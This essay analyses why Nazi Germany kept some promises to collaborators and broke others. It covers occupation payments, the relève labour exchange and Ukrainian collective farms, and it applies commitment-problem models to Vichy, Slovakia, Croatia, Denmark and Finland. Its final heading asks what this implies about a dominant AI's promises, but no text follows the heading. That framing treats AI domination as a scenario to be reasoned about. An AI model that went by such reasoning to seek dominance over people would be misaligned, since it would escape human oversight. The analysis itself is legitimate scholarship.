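Rivalry among German agencies better explains why collaborators were hopeful than why they were disappointed. Hitler said so little to them that he could hardly have kept so many people hopeful for so long on his own. Most of the encouragement came from lower officials, many of whom believed what they were saying. Laval had known Abetz for months and could see that he really did want a Franco-German partnership, but that was no evidence that Hitler wanted one.

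The quarrels among German agencies also gave collaborators someone to blame. Quisling could blame Terboven for his troubles, and Mussert could blame the SS. They could easily believe that Hitler would put things right if someone told him the truth. Each refusal then looked like a victory for a hostile faction in Berlin, which a friendly faction might soon reverse. Such reversals did occasionally happen on small matters, and Vlasov eventually got his divisions.

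The officers who worked with Vlasov also gave him an office, leaflets and an army badge, which looked like first steps toward keeping their promises. Most of the Russians who joined him assumed that Nazi policy had some logic to it. Germany would obviously gain from having the Russian people on its side, so they expected its government to see this eventually. Many Germans around them expected the same, and both groups took a long time to accept that Hitler could overrule them all.

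Some of the encouragement was deliberate deception. On 5 April 1943 Ribbentrop told a committee preparing material on the future of Europe that its propaganda could promise other states independence, although he expected Germany's complete security to do away with frontiers and sovereignty. The propaganda was to assure every nation of its due place in the new Europe and avoid details. Army commanders in the east were more careful. When they ordered better food and schooling in February 1943, they forbade anyone to publish the orders, so that the population would not make demands or feel cheated if things did not improve.

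There is little evidence that Hitler planned for sincere subordinates to raise hopes that he would then ignore. But he benefited, because Germany got soldiers and labour while he remained free of any promise. A collaborator would have struggled to protect himself by judging the honesty of the Germans he met. Mikhail Lukin, a Soviet general captured in October 1941, protected himself better by refusing to work with the Germans unless they immediately gave him troops and equipment. He did not support Stalin's government, and some Germans considered him as a possible leader before they settled on Vlasov, but he did not trust them. They did not meet his condition, and he remained a prisoner.

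## Did wartime exploitation leave Germany nothing to give?

When Hitler ruled out a Russian army in June 1943, he talked about coal and the workers he needed to produce it. His answer suggests a more practical reason for the collaborators' disappointments. Germany barely had the resources to fight the war, and the collaborators kept asking for things it was already using.

After Montoire, Pétain told the French that collaboration might soon improve the lot of the prisoners and lower the occupation costs. But the prisoners were working in Germany, some of them in munitions plants, and the occupation payments bought French goods that the German forces wanted. Ukrainian peasants hoped for land, but the German army meant to live off it. On this explanation, Germany would have withheld these concessions even without a plan to cheat anyone, because it could not give up the labour, money and land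 and keep fighting on the same scale.

### What France paid

The armistice of June 1940 required France to pay for the German troops occupying it, and Germany set the charge at 20 million Reichsmarks a day. At the exchange rate Germany imposed, 20 francs to the mark, that came to 400 million francs a day, or 146 billion francs a year. France's entire economic output in 1939 was 433 billion francs.

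The exchange rate also let Germany take more from France. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, cite the economic historian Alan Milward's estimate that the rate overvalued the mark by at least 50 per cent. At a fairer rate of about 13 francs to the mark, the same 20 million marks would have cost France roughly 267 million francs a day. French shopkeepers could not legally make up the difference by charging German soldiers more, because a decree of 20 June 1940 froze all prices, according to INHA, France's national institute of art history.

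The Banque de France credited the occupation money to a German account, and the Germans spent it in France as they liked. Pierre Arnoult, a French finance official, later wrote that the Germans had always paid properly, "but they paid with the money that they stole from us". Hans Hemmen, who led the German economic delegation, admitted to the French that the occupation charge was very heavy. He said Germany knew from experience how ruinous such payments were, and reminded them of the Treaty of Versailles.

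Occhino and colleagues measured the burden by comparing Milward's figures for the payments with an existing estimate of French output. They counted money that reached the German authorities, but not credits still held at the Banque de France or anything the Germans seized without compensation.

| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French output |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (from the armistice) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
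| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (until the liberation) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

The percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the output figures leave out a large black market. The payments also seem to include more than the daily charge. By 1943 Germany was demanding 500 million francs a day, or 182.5 billion a year, but the table shows 273.6 billion. Part of the gap may be French exports that Germany took on credit. Under a clearing agreement, France paid its own exporters and recorded a German debt, which had reached 118.8 billion francs by the end of 1943. That December, Vichy's finance minister, Pierre Cathala, was still claiming that Germany would one day repay it.

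Adjusted for inflation, the payments over the whole occupation added up to 111 per cent of France's output in 1939. The indemnity France paid after losing the war of 1870–71 was 25 per cent of a year's output. The reparations Germany owed between 1923 and 1931 came to 83 per cent, and Germany defaulted on them. The economists also used a growth model to estimate that French households would have had to consume 16 per cent less for twenty years, even before counting the workers France lost to Germany.

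In *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (2008), the published version of the study, Occhino, Oosterlinck and White conclude that this was probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact" (quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *France Under Nazi Rule*, 2008). An intact state was very useful to Germany. French officials collected taxes, sold government bonds and enforced rationing, so until 1943 Germany needed fewer than 40,000 occupation officers to run the country, many of them unfit or too old for the front.

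I would not lean too hard on the word "maximum", though.

The political scientist Peter Liberman, whom Occhino and colleagues cite, found that Germany took a larger share of income from the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway, where native civil servants also stayed in their jobs.

Germany needed the money. Milward estimated that over the whole war Germany's revenue from the occupied countries equalled 40 per cent of what it raised from its own taxpayers, and that 42 per cent of this occupation revenue came from France. French payments were therefore worth about a sixth of Germany's own tax revenue.

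Early in the occupation, however, Germany had more francs than it could spend, and the surplus piled up as unused credits. Cutting the occupation charge when Laval asked in late 1940 would have done the German war effort very little harm. In 1941 Germany lowered the charge to 300 million francs a day, or 15 million Reichsmarks. This was the figure in the unratified Paris Protocols, so Darlan got that part of his exchange for a while. Once Germany had a use for the money, it raised the charge to 500 million francs a day, more than France had paid at the start.

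Food was harder to spare. Many Nazi leaders believed that Germany had lost the First World War because hunger broke morale at home, and they were determined to keep German rations high. *Famine As an Instrument of Nazi Occupation Policy* gives the official order of priority as German troops, then German civilians, then the occupied peoples. By the end of 1943 the French meat ration had fallen to 120 grams a week, a third of its 1940 level, according to Lyautey and Elie (2019), in *German Agricultural Occupation of France and Ukraine, 1940–1944*. The bread ration fell too, in a year when France supplied 46 per cent of Germany's bread grain imports. Even friendly officials in Paris could not feed the French better without reducing Germany's food imports.

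### Three workers for one prisoner

In the summer of 1942 Germany and Vichy made a bargain with unusually clear terms. Hitler had appointed Fritz Sauckel that March to find foreign workers for German industry, and Sauckel particularly wanted skilled men from France. On 12 May Laval wrote to Ribbentrop and offered French labour, before Germany had demanded it, as a contribution to the fight against Bolshevism. According to *La Résistance face au Service du Travail Obligatoire* (Spina, 2019), Laval and Sauckel then agreed that for every three skilled workers who went to Germany, one prisoner of war who came from a farming family or had worked on a farm would return home. The French called the scheme the *relève*, the word for one shift relieving another.

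Laval gave the totals when he met a train of 1,000 returning prisoners at Compiègne on 11 August. According to *War Workers for Germany*, a London cable in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, he said that Hitler wanted 150,000 specialists and had agreed to release 50,000 prisoners once France had sent the specialists. With 1.2 million prisoners still in Germany, about one in 24 would be released even if the scheme worked perfectly.

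Germany gained two workers from every exchange and got trained men in place of farm labourers. It probably gained from the returning farmers too, since it was taking so much of what French farms produced. It also seems to have sent back some men of little use to it. Time's *France Factories at Work* described 452 sick and wounded prisoners arriving in Paris while six trainloads of healthy workers left the country. The magazine was hostile to Laval and described only one train of prisoners, so its report does not prove a general practice.

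Few French workers volunteered. In early October a Vichy official said that only 17,000 skilled workers had gone and that France still had to find 133,000, according to the Auckland Star's *French Hold Back* (1942). Spina counts 50,000 departures over the summer, and the Musée de la Libération's *L'affiche de la relève* (2020) gives 70,000 volunteers in all. The larger figures probably include unskilled workers, who did not count towards the exchange. At three skilled workers for each prisoner, 17,000 would have freed fewer than 6,000 prisoners.

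Spina writes that Laval had known from the beginning that he would not find enough volunteers and would have to force people to go. A law of 4 September 1942 let the government assign men aged 18 to 50 and women aged 21 to 35 to any work it considered in the national interest. City of Paris' *The War Goes On* points out that the law did not mention work abroad. More than 250,000 workers left under it between October and February. Sauckel demanded another 250,000 in January 1943, and on 16 February Vichy created the Service du travail obligatoire (STO), a compulsory labour service that called up whole age groups of young men. The STO sent 165,000 people to Germany in six weeks.

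EHRI's *Service du Travail Obligatoire*, an entry by the European Holocaust research network, says France sent about 650,000 men and 44,000 women in total. The Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, attributes at least 390,000 of the workers who arrived by 1943 to what it calls the "actual and apparent exchange" for prisoners. At the advertised rate of one prisoner for every three workers, they would have freed 130,000 men if every worker had counted. But the terms Laval announced covered only specialists and only 50,000 releases.

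In April 1943 Sauckel offered some of the remaining prisoners the chance to become "free" workers. According to evidence in the Harvard Law School Nuremberg Trials Project, a prisoner who signed a contract could then get permission to visit France, but only if the men who had gone on leave before him came back. Of the first 1,000 men with permits, 43 stayed in France. By August, 2,000 out of 8,000 were staying, even though this put other prisoners' leave at risk, and Germany lost a worker each time.

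The relève was a bad bargain for France, but not a clear example of Germany reneging. Germany had stated its terms, and some prisoners did come home. Frenchmen had more reason to accuse Laval of deceiving them, because he advertised the scheme as voluntary while expecting to make it compulsory. He had also offered Germany the workers before bargaining over what France would get for them.

### Why the Germans kept the collective farms

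In the occupied Soviet Union, Germany wanted grain but had no national government to collect it. Stalin's regime had forced Ukrainian peasants into collective farms, or kolkhozes, where party officials decided what to sow, when to harvest and how much the state would pay. Most of the peasants wanted their own family farms, and Lyautey and Elie write that the peasants began dividing up the kolkhozes themselves when Soviet power collapsed.

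German officials disagreed about what to do with the Soviet collective farms. Many in Rosenberg's ministry and the Foreign Office wanted to distribute the land among the peasants. Himmler's SS wanted big estates under German settlers. Most of the officials responsible for food supplies, including Herbert Backe, wanted to keep the collective farms. Backe ran German food policy and became agriculture minister in 1942.

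Their reason was that a kolkhoz made grain easy to take. If a thousand families farmed separately, German inspectors would have to check a thousand barns, and each family could hide a few sacks before the inspectors came. On a collective farm the crop went into a common store, and the Germans could take their share before the workers got anything. Otto Schiller, a leading German agricultural expert, wrote in 1943 that the system seemed "ideal" for acquiring produce because the peasants never had it in their hands. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Forced Labour* (2012), Backe remarked that if the Soviets had not set up collective farms, the Germans would have had to invent them.

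Officials also had practical objections to breaking up the farms. The Soviets had removed or destroyed much of the machinery as they retreated, draft animals were scarce, and most of the peasants left in the villages were women, because the army had taken the men or Stalin's police had deported or killed them. Officials feared that dividing the land in these conditions would cause chaos and lose them a harvest.

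Rosenberg announced an agrarian reform in February 1942, which gave the peasants something closer to a promise than a hope. The historian Alexander Dallin, quoted in Weapons and Warfare, thought that delays in carrying it out and "the impression of deceit" cancelled any good it might have done. He also blamed the broader plan to make the east a colony. Families given land in 1942 would have been in the way of the settlers Himmler wanted to bring in later, so the needs of the war economy were not the only obstacle to reform.

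The occupied Soviet territories delivered about five million tonnes of bread grain to the Germans, and Ukraine accounted for roughly 60 per cent of all Soviet deliveries. These figures exclude what German troops looted. Even so, Ukraine never fully fed the German forces in the east, let alone became the granary for all of Europe that Backe had imagined.

### Would concessions have paid for themselves?

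The officials who favoured land reform thought Germany could get more by making concessions. A peasant who owned his field might work harder and have less reason to join the partisans. French workers might have gone to Germany more willingly if their government had won a peace treaty or the return of most of the prisoners. The Economics Ministry's warning of October 1940 about running an economy with subjugated nations rested on the same idea. If these officials were right, Germany's shortages were a reason to make concessions and can't explain why it refused.

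Compulsion did cause serious problems. By Spina's count, nearly 250,000 Frenchmen evaded the labour draft. About three quarters hid on farms, but 40,000 to 50,000 joined the *maquis*, the armed bands in the countryside. Hardly any such bands had existed before the autumn of 1942. That October, 12,000 workers in and around Oullins, near Lyon, went on strike against the call-up, and Vichy had to release the strikers it had arrested. Charles d'Aragon, a member of the Resistance, later wrote that Laval had supplied the movement with recruits.

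Farm output fell too. Between 1939 and 1944 the area under potatoes in France shrank by 38 per cent and the area under wheat by 9 per cent. German officials got French farmers to plant far more oilseeds, but the yield per hectare fell from 1.09 tonnes before the war to 0.6 in 1943. Some of the decline may reflect under-reporting, since farmers who reported smaller harvests had to hand over less.

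Political concessions would probably not have solved this, because even a peace treaty would not have supplied the missing coal and nitrates. Lyautey and Elie attribute the poor oilseed yields at least partly to a lack of fertiliser, of which French farmers had less than 55 per cent of their prewar supply, and less than 35 per cent after 1943. Liberman similarly thinks that industrial output in western Europe fell because raw materials ran short, and that resistance played no real part.

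Germany also extracted a lot without making concessions. France paid over a third of its output in 1941 and 1942 and more than half in 1943, without getting the treaty it asked for. According to The Wilson Quarterly, France gave more money and manpower than the armistice required because its leaders in 1941 expected Britain to surrender soon and wanted a better place in Hitler's Europe. About 250,000 French people volunteered for work in Germany over four years, and the first compulsory labour law sent as many in about five months. These figures don't show how many would have volunteered for a better offer, since Germany never tried one. But Sauckel could see that compulsion worked, and French officials were carrying out most of it.

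Germany also had little interest in concessions that would bring benefits only after a few years. According to Occhino and colleagues, following Milward, its leaders planned for a quick war in 1940 and saw no need to make full use of French industry. Some officials even wanted to turn France back into a farming country. After the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled in the winter of 1941–42, Germany needed as much as it could get immediately.

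To illustrate with invented numbers, if dividing up the collective farms had cut the first harvest by 20 per cent and then raised each later one by 10 per cent, compared with what the kolkhozes would have produced, Germany would have needed two good years to make up for the bad one. If it had started in 1942, it would have had only part of the 1943 harvest before the Red Army drove it out, and it left Ukraine for good in the spring of 1944. Nobody in Berlin knew those dates in 1942, but the men feeding the army needed food for it that winter. The SS planned decades ahead, but it wanted the land for Germans.

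The objection is therefore more convincing for Ukraine than for France. In France, the Germans had a working state that delivered most of what they asked for, and it is hard to see how a treaty could have got them much more. In Ukraine, they had to collect what they wanted themselves, got less than they had counted on, and turned a partly friendly population into an enemy. Land reform might have helped there, especially if they had begun it in 1941, but the peasants would still have needed animals, tools and some reason to believe they could keep the land.

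### Promises that would have cost nothing

A peace treaty with France would have ended the legal basis for France's occupation payments, and the French would have expected their prisoners back. The needs of the war economy are therefore a good reason why Germany would not sign one while the fighting lasted. They also explain the harsh rate of exchange in the relève and the rise in the daily occupation charge after 1941.

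But collaborators also asked for assurances about what would happen after the war. Hitler could have told Pétain in October 1940 that France would keep its European frontiers apart from Alsace-Lorraine, or told Mussert that there would still be a Dutch state. Such promises might have caused trouble with Italy or the SS, but Germany could have made them without releasing prisoners or taking wheat or anything else from the war economy. When Hitler finally promised Quisling an independent Norway in 1943, he did not have to give up any Norwegian goods.

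The timing also counts against exploitation as a general explanation. Germany was under the least economic pressure in the second half of 1940, when it expected a short war and had more French money than it could spend. Yet Hitler was no more willing to commit himself then than in 1943, when Germany was short of nearly everything and he turned down Ribbentrop's proposed confederation.

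## Where did Germany keep its bargains, and what leverage explains it?

Hitler refused to make even promises that would not have harmed the war economy, but Germany gave some of its partners much of what it had offered them, and they kept it for years. Slovakia and Croatia had states of their own. Denmark kept its elected government until August 1943, and Finland fought beside Germany for three years without a German governor in Helsinki.

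### Slovakia and Croatia

Slovakia made its bargain with Germany under threat. In March 1939 Germany was about to occupy what remained of the Czech lands and wanted the Slovaks to break away first. When the Slovak prime minister would not declare independence at once, German emissaries turned to his predecessor, a Catholic priest named Jozef Tiso. Hitler met him in Berlin on 13 March and, according to Slovakia's Nation's Memory Institute, threatened that neighbouring states would occupy Slovakia. The Slovak parliament declared independence the next day.

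Germany and Slovakia signed a treaty in Berlin on 23 March. Germany agreed to protect Slovakia's political independence and territorial integrity, according to The China Mail's *Germany's Treaty with Slovakia* (1939). In return, German forces could build and occupy fortifications in a zone along Slovakia's western border, and Slovakia agreed to run its army and foreign policy in close agreement with Germany. Hitler had turned the Czech lands into a German protectorate a week earlier, and Tiso was anxious to stress that Slovakia's status was different. The Evening Post's *German Protection* (1939) quoted him as saying, "Slovakia is under German protection, but we are not a protectorate".

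The territorial guarantee failed on the day of the signing. Hungary attacked from the east, Germany did not defend Slovakia, and the Slovaks had to give up a strip of land. Germany kept the political promise much longer, though it interfered a good deal. In July 1940 Hitler made Tiso replace ministers with men closer to Berlin. But Tiso stayed at the head of the state, even though he wanted a Christian, corporative order and, according to GlobalSecurity's *1939-1945*, opposed the Nazification sought by the Hlinka Guard's radicals.

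Slovakia had little power to make Germany keep its promise. It sent troops against Poland and the Soviet Union, but Germany could have managed without them. The better explanation is that keeping the promise served Germany's own aims. The Nation's Memory Institute writes that Germany considered a satellite Slovak state the best arrangement for its new order in central Europe. Wide diplomatic recognition added little protection, since other states could withdraw it as quickly as they had granted it (Považan 2014, *Slovakia 1939*).

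In 1942 Germany kept another promise to Slovakia for the same reason. The Slovak government deported about 58,000 Jews, nearly all of whom Germany murdered, and agreed to pay Germany 500 Reichsmarks for each person deported. Germany promised that the deportees would never return and that it would not claim the property they left in Slovakia.

The arrangement broke down in August 1944, when part of the Slovak army rose against Tiso's government and German troops occupied the country. Tiso remained president until the Red Army arrived in 1945, but he had very little independence.

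Germany turned to Ante Pavelić to lead Croatia only after others had refused it. On 27 March 1941, as he prepared to attack Yugoslavia, Hitler offered Croatia to Hungary, whose regent declined. German envoys then asked Vladko Maček, the leader of the most popular Croatian party, to govern an independent state, and he refused twice. Pavelić led a small fascist movement, the Ustaše, from exile in Italy. His supporters proclaimed the state on 10 April with German help, and he reached Zagreb five days later with fewer than 200 men.

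Germany said its troops would leave Croatia as soon as possible. Within two weeks it instead agreed with Italy to divide the country into two occupation zones, because it wanted the raw materials in the north and the route to Greece. Italy guaranteed Croatia's independence and frontiers in a treaty of 18 May and annexed much of the Dalmatian coast on the same day. It withdrew its troops from some of the remaining territory, then sent them back in the autumn. The German Foreign Ministry had told its envoy in Zagreb to support the Italians at all times.

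Pavelić got a state that was smaller and less independent than he had hoped, and it lasted until May 1945. If Germany had rewarded partners according to what they could offer, Maček would have been in a far stronger position because he had a mass following. That following allowed him to turn Germany down, while Pavelić accepted a limited state because he had no other way to power.

### Denmark

Germany gave Denmark and Norway the same assurance of their independence on the morning it invaded them. The Danish government protested, but stopped fighting within hours and stayed in office. Norway's King and cabinet escaped, so the Germans had to look for somebody else to govern there.

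Germany honoured a surprising amount of this assurance. Denmark kept its king, parliament, courts, police and a small army. It dealt with Berlin through the Foreign Office rather than a Reichskommissar. In March 1943 it held a free parliamentary election, the only one of its kind in a country under German occupation, and the Danish Nazis won about two per cent of the vote.

In return, the Danes made a series of concessions. They handed over several torpedo boats in early 1941. That summer they arrested and banned their Communists, in breach of their own constitution, and in November they joined the Anti-Comintern Pact under heavy German pressure. They also sold Germany large amounts of meat and butter. Their government could threaten to resign. Germany would then have had to find officials and policemen to run the country, and it had more urgent uses for such people. A quiet Denmark was also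 useful to Germany as propaganda.

The arrangement ended after a summer of strikes and sabotage. On 28 August 1943 the Germans demanded that the Danish government declare a state of emergency, ban strikes and introduce the death penalty for sabotage. The government refused. The next day the German army imposed martial law and disarmed the Danish forces, while the Danish navy sank many of its own ships to keep them out of German hands. Five weeks later the Germans tried to round up Denmark's Jews, most of whom escaped to Sweden.

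By August 1943 the Danish government could no longer keep the country quiet, which had been its value to Germany. After the government had gone, Danish farmers went on delivering food and senior civil servants went on running the ministries. This suggests that the food had not protected the Danes until then. The government's threat to resign was weaker than it had looked, and it worked for over three years partly because the Germans did not test it.

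### Finland

Finland had the strongest position of the four. It joined the attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941 to recover the territory it had lost in the Winter War of 1939–40, and it never signed a treaty of alliance with Germany. German troops used northern Finland, and Germany wanted the nickel from the Petsamo mines. In return, Finland got weapons, grain and a powerful partner against an enemy it could not have fought alone.

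Finland kept its own parliament and government, and its army stayed under its own commander, Marshal Mannerheim, who declined to join in an assault on Leningrad. Germany accepted this because it needed the Finnish army, not because it respected Finnish independence. In July 1941 Hitler was privately talking of turning Finland into a federated part of the Reich, but he could not do so during the war without losing that army and leaving a long stretch of the front open.

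Germany and Finland depended on each other. When Finland explored peace terms with Moscow in the spring of 1944, Germany cut off arms and grain. The Red Army launched a huge offensive against the Finns in June, and Ribbentrop went to Helsinki to demand a commitment in exchange for help. On 26 June President Risto Ryti gave him a letter promising not to make a separate peace without German consent. Germany sent anti-tank weapons, aircraft and a brigade of assault guns, and the front held.

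Ryti resigned on 1 August. Mannerheim succeeded him and told the Germans that the letter had bound only Ryti. In September Finland signed an armistice with the Soviet Union and then had to drive the German troops out of Lapland. Germany kept its side of that summer's bargain, but Finland did not, because Ryti had written the letter in a form his successor could disown.

### The commitment problem

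Five years earlier, Finland had been the one doubting another country's promise. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, and the Winter War followed. The political scientist James Fearon says in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that one of their main reasons was that they could not trust Stalin to stop there. Once he had the islands, he could have used them to press for more, as he was doing with the Baltic states.

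Fearon uses the case to illustrate a commitment problem, in which a promise is not believable because the promiser will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop him. A deal can fail for this reason even when both sides prefer it to a fight and neither is lying or mistaken about the other, because both can see that one of them will have reason to break it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers with no sheriff to protect them, who would rather live in peace than risk a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of meeting again keeps people honest in many dealings, but not in this one, because the first betrayal may kill the victim.

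In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that several kinds of commitment problem have the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. A side that is weak now but will soon be strong has to placate its opponent with promises about the future. The most it can credibly promise is everything the two sides will have to divide in future, minus what it will then be able to take by force, because it would never have to settle for less than it could take.

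Suppose, using invented numbers, that an occupied country's goods and labour are worth 100. During the war Germany could extract 60 by force, after paying for the extra troops, so it could credibly promise to leave the country up to 40. After final victory, with its army free, Germany could extract 95, and any promise to leave the country more than 5 would depend on Hitler's goodwill. A collaborator could therefore have some reason to believe a German promise about next year's administration, but very little reason to believe one about the terms after a German victory.

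In Powell's notation, a peaceful deal breaks down when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

B is the total value to be divided. M₁ is what the rising side could secure by fighting, M₂ is what the declining side could secure by fighting, and t and t+1 are the present and next periods. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts later benefits. The left side of the formula measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side measures what the two sides together save by not fighting. If the shift is larger than the saving, the declining side does better to fight now than to wait.

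Fearon and Powell were explaining wars between states, but most collaborators had no army, so they could only withhold their help or ask Germany to keep its side of the bargain first. France in June 1940 was an exception, because its government could have continued the war from North Africa.

### When does it pay to keep a promise?

A much cruder rule is enough for most of the German cases. A stronger party that cares only about its own advantage will keep a promise when

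C ≤ F + P

C is what the stronger party gives up by keeping its promise. F is the value of the future help it would lose by breaking the promise. P is any further penalty for breaking it, such as resistance, the troops needed to replace a friendly government, or alarm among other partners. The numbers in the table are again invented.

| Partner | C | F | P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, and able to stop helping | 20 | 30 | 10 | Keep the promise, since 20 is less than 40 |
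| The same partner, after giving everything | 20 | 2 | 5 | Break it, since 20 is more than 7 |
| Useful, but certain to go on helping | 20 | 0 | 5 | Break it, since 20 is more than 5 |
| Of little use, but asking for little | 3 | 2 | 5 | Keep it, since 3 is less than 7 |

The partner in the second row has lost his value. The partner in the third row is still valuable, but he is so reliable that Germany would get his help whether or not it kept its word, so F is zero and he has no leverage. Slovakia belongs roughly in the last row for most of the war, and Finland in the first. Denmark was also in the first row until 1943, when its government could no longer keep order.

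The rule assumes that Germany weighed its advantage sensibly, which is doubtful for Hitler, and that it knew what a partner would do if let down. The Danish case shows that the partner's threat only has to be convincing.

### What Vichy had to bargain with

In June 1940 France still had a large navy, a colonial empire from Morocco to Indochina, and much home territory that the Germans had not yet reached. The University of Sydney's *Robert O. Paxton, 'Vichy France'*, a reader's summary of the best-known history of the regime, explains why these mattered to Germany. A French government in exile with ships and African bases could have helped Britain far more than the Norwegian or Dutch one. Occupying all of France would also have required a great many troops just as Germany was preparing to invade Britain.

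Germany therefore offered an armistice that left about a third of France unoccupied and included an explicit promise about the navy. Joseph Kennedy, the American ambassador in London, cabled the terms to Washington (*740.00119 European War 1939/394*). France was to collect most of its warships in home ports and disarm them under German or Italian control. Germany solemnly declared that it did not intend to use them in the war, except for units to watch the coast and sweep mines.

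Germany kept this promise for more than two years. Keeping it required little sacrifice, because Germany did not have the sailors to man the ships. Breaking it might have driven the fleet and the French colonies over to Britain. The French could occasionally use this position to stop a German action. In October 1940 the Germans began expelling German Jews into France, and Vichy protested so angrily that the Germans stopped, the historian Robert Paxton recalls in an interview with Dawsey in *Confronting the Histories of Vichy and European Fascism*. Vichy objected to Germany using France as a dumping ground. It was not trying to protect the Jews, against whom it was already passing laws of its own.

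Vichy lost nearly all of this leverage in less than three weeks, and by the end of November 1942 it was "without an army, empire, or fleet" (WW2Days, *French Scuttle Mediterranean Fleet*). American and British forces landed in Morocco and Algeria on 8 November, and within days the French commanders there changed sides. Laval allowed German forces into Tunisia, hoping to save the unoccupied zone, but German troops marched into it on 11 November anyway. Germany then disbanded the 100,000-man army that the armistice had allowed France. On 27 November the Germans tried to seize the fleet at Toulon, and its crews sank it at its moorings.

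The sequence fits the rule very well. Once North Africa was lost, Germany could no longer lose it by offending Vichy, and it broke both the promise about the fleet and the arrangement about the zone. But keeping the bargain had also become more dangerous for Germany, because the Allies now held the opposite shore of the Mediterranean and the French coast was lightly defended. Hitler might have occupied the south for that reason even if Vichy had kept some of its leverage.

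Pétain's government remained in office after November 1942, and Germany still needed French officials, police and railwaymen. Vichy could still have threatened to withdraw them, but it had shown for two years that it would not.

### Who wanted collaboration more?

Paxton's *Vichy France* (1972) changed how historians understood that behaviour. Until then the standard account was Robert Aron's, which relied mainly on transcripts of postwar trials. The defendants had every reason to say that the Germans had forced them to cooperate. Paxton studied captured German records and found that in 1940 the Germans cared about military security and booty and took little interest in how Vichy ran France. He concluded that collaboration was "a French proposal that Hitler ultimately rejected" (quoted in Prinz, *Vor und nach Paxton*, 2007).

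According to Prinz, Paxton gave two reasons for Vichy's eagerness. Its leaders wanted a good place for France in a Europe that they expected Germany to dominate. They also wanted to remake France through an authoritarian programme called the National Revolution, which they could only do under the occupation if the Germans tolerated them. This second aim badly weakened their bargaining position, because it made a threat to stop helping less believable. If Pétain had resigned or moved to Algiers, he would have deprived Germany of a convenient administration, but he would also have given up his chance to undo the Republic.

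Paxton found that Vichy helped deport Jews in the hope of regaining authority in other areas, including the occupied zone. It did not regain that authority, and its antisemitic policy gave the Germans another way to influence French government. Vichy had supplied the police before agreeing on what it would get in return, as Laval also did when he offered French workers in 1942. A reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (1972) summed up Paxton's case as proof that Vichy made German looting more efficient without softening the occupation. If so, Germany had a lot to lose from a French refusal, but Vichy made very little use of this leverage.

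Later historians have mostly confirmed Paxton's findings, but Prinz thinks he lost sight of how much pressure the Germans applied. This criticism matters for judging Vichy's leverage, because Germany held well over a million French prisoners of war, controlled Paris and the industrial north, and could close the boundary between the zones whenever it liked. A French minister who considered threatening Germany in 1941 had to think about what would happen to those prisoners. Vichy probably could have asked for more than it did, especially before November 1942, but doing so would have put other people's lives at serious risk.

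France's failure to get a peace treaty also shows the limits of leverage. In the autumn of 1940 it had more to bargain with than any other defeated country, but Hitler still gave Pétain no terms at Montoire. The French fleet and empire provided leverage mainly because they could rejoin the war on Britain's side, and Germany had already made concessions in the armistice to keep them neutral. To get more, Vichy would have had to threaten again to rejoin the war, but its forces instead fired on the British at Dakar and later in Syria. Britain had already made that threat less plausible in July 1940 by attacking the French fleet in Algeria and killing nearly 1,300 sailors.

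### Movements with no way back

If leverage matters, the collaborators least able to stop helping Germany should have received the least. The fascist parties are a good test because many of their leaders had cut themselves off from their own countries. Quisling and Mussert could expect treason trials if Germany lost, and both were executed after the war. They could not go over to the Allies, and they had too few followers at home to survive without German protection.

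Hirschfeld writes that such leaders became mere puppets and useful tools. Besides the western fascists, he names the Iron Guard in Romania and the Arrow Cross in Hungary, and these two make the best comparison. The Iron Guard shared much of the Nazis' outlook, but when it rose against General Ion Antonescu, its partner in government, in January 1941, Hitler backed Antonescu. The general controlled an army that Germany wanted for the invasion of the Soviet Union, and he could keep order around the Romanian oilfields. The Germans gave some of the Guard's leaders refuge, and their presence there reminded Antonescu that he could be replaced.

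In Hungary, Hitler worked for years with the conservative regent, Miklós Horthy, and put the fascist Arrow Cross in power in October 1944, after Horthy tried to leave the war. Germany preferred partners who could keep the state running and turned to committed fascists once those partners failed or defected. We would expect this from the rule, although the fascists' unpopularity would have made them a poor choice anyway.

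Quisling is an awkward exception. He had as little leverage as anyone, yet in 1943 Germany promised him an independent Norway. Neither Mussert nor Pétain ever got an equivalent promise.

### A rival explanation, or a condition for the others?

Leverage does not explain Hitler's aims, such as absorbing the Netherlands or filling Ukraine with German farmers. Those aims determined how much he would give up by keeping a promise, and leverage determined whether he could ignore it for the time being. Accepting a Slovak state meant giving up almost nothing because he had no settlement plan for Slovakia. Accepting an independent Ukraine would have meant giving up the empire he was fighting for. Finland's independence also conflicted with what he said in July 1941, but he needed the Finnish army, so he left Finland alone.

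On this view, leverage is compatible with explanations based on the racial plans or on Hitler's refusal to commit himself before victory. Those explanations describe what Germany would do when it was free to choose, and most collaborators did not limit that freedom. The demands of the war economy made concessions harder for Germany to grant, but they also made a partner's help more valuable, and in Denmark they probably helped to preserve a government for three years.

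The rule can be made to fit any outcome unless the values of C, F and P come from evidence other than the outcome itself. If Hitler refused a concession, for example, one could always say that granting it would have meant giving up too much. For Finland and the French fleet, independent evidence shows roughly what Germany stood to lose and when that was no longer at risk.

Leverage explains German policy least well in the occupied Soviet Union. After Stalingrad, Germany badly needed soldiers and a quieter population behind the front. That gave Hitler good reason to issue the proclamation that several of his ministers and generals wanted, and to honour it while the fighting lasted, since he could have broken any promise after a victory. He still refused. He may have feared that even a false promise would encourage Russians and Ukrainians to organise, or he may have thought too little of them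 to believe their help was worth having. Neither motive has much to do with how much the other side could give or withhold.

Leverage also fails to explain Croatia, where Germany kept backing Pavelić even though he had little of it. His regime massacred so many Serbs that it drove many of the survivors into the resistance, which then tied down German troops. The German general in Zagreb, Edmund Glaise-Horstenau, wanted him removed. By 1943 Pavelić was doing Germany considerable harm and could hardly have switched sides, but Hitler kept him in power until the end of the war.

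## What would each explanation imply about a dominant AI's promises?

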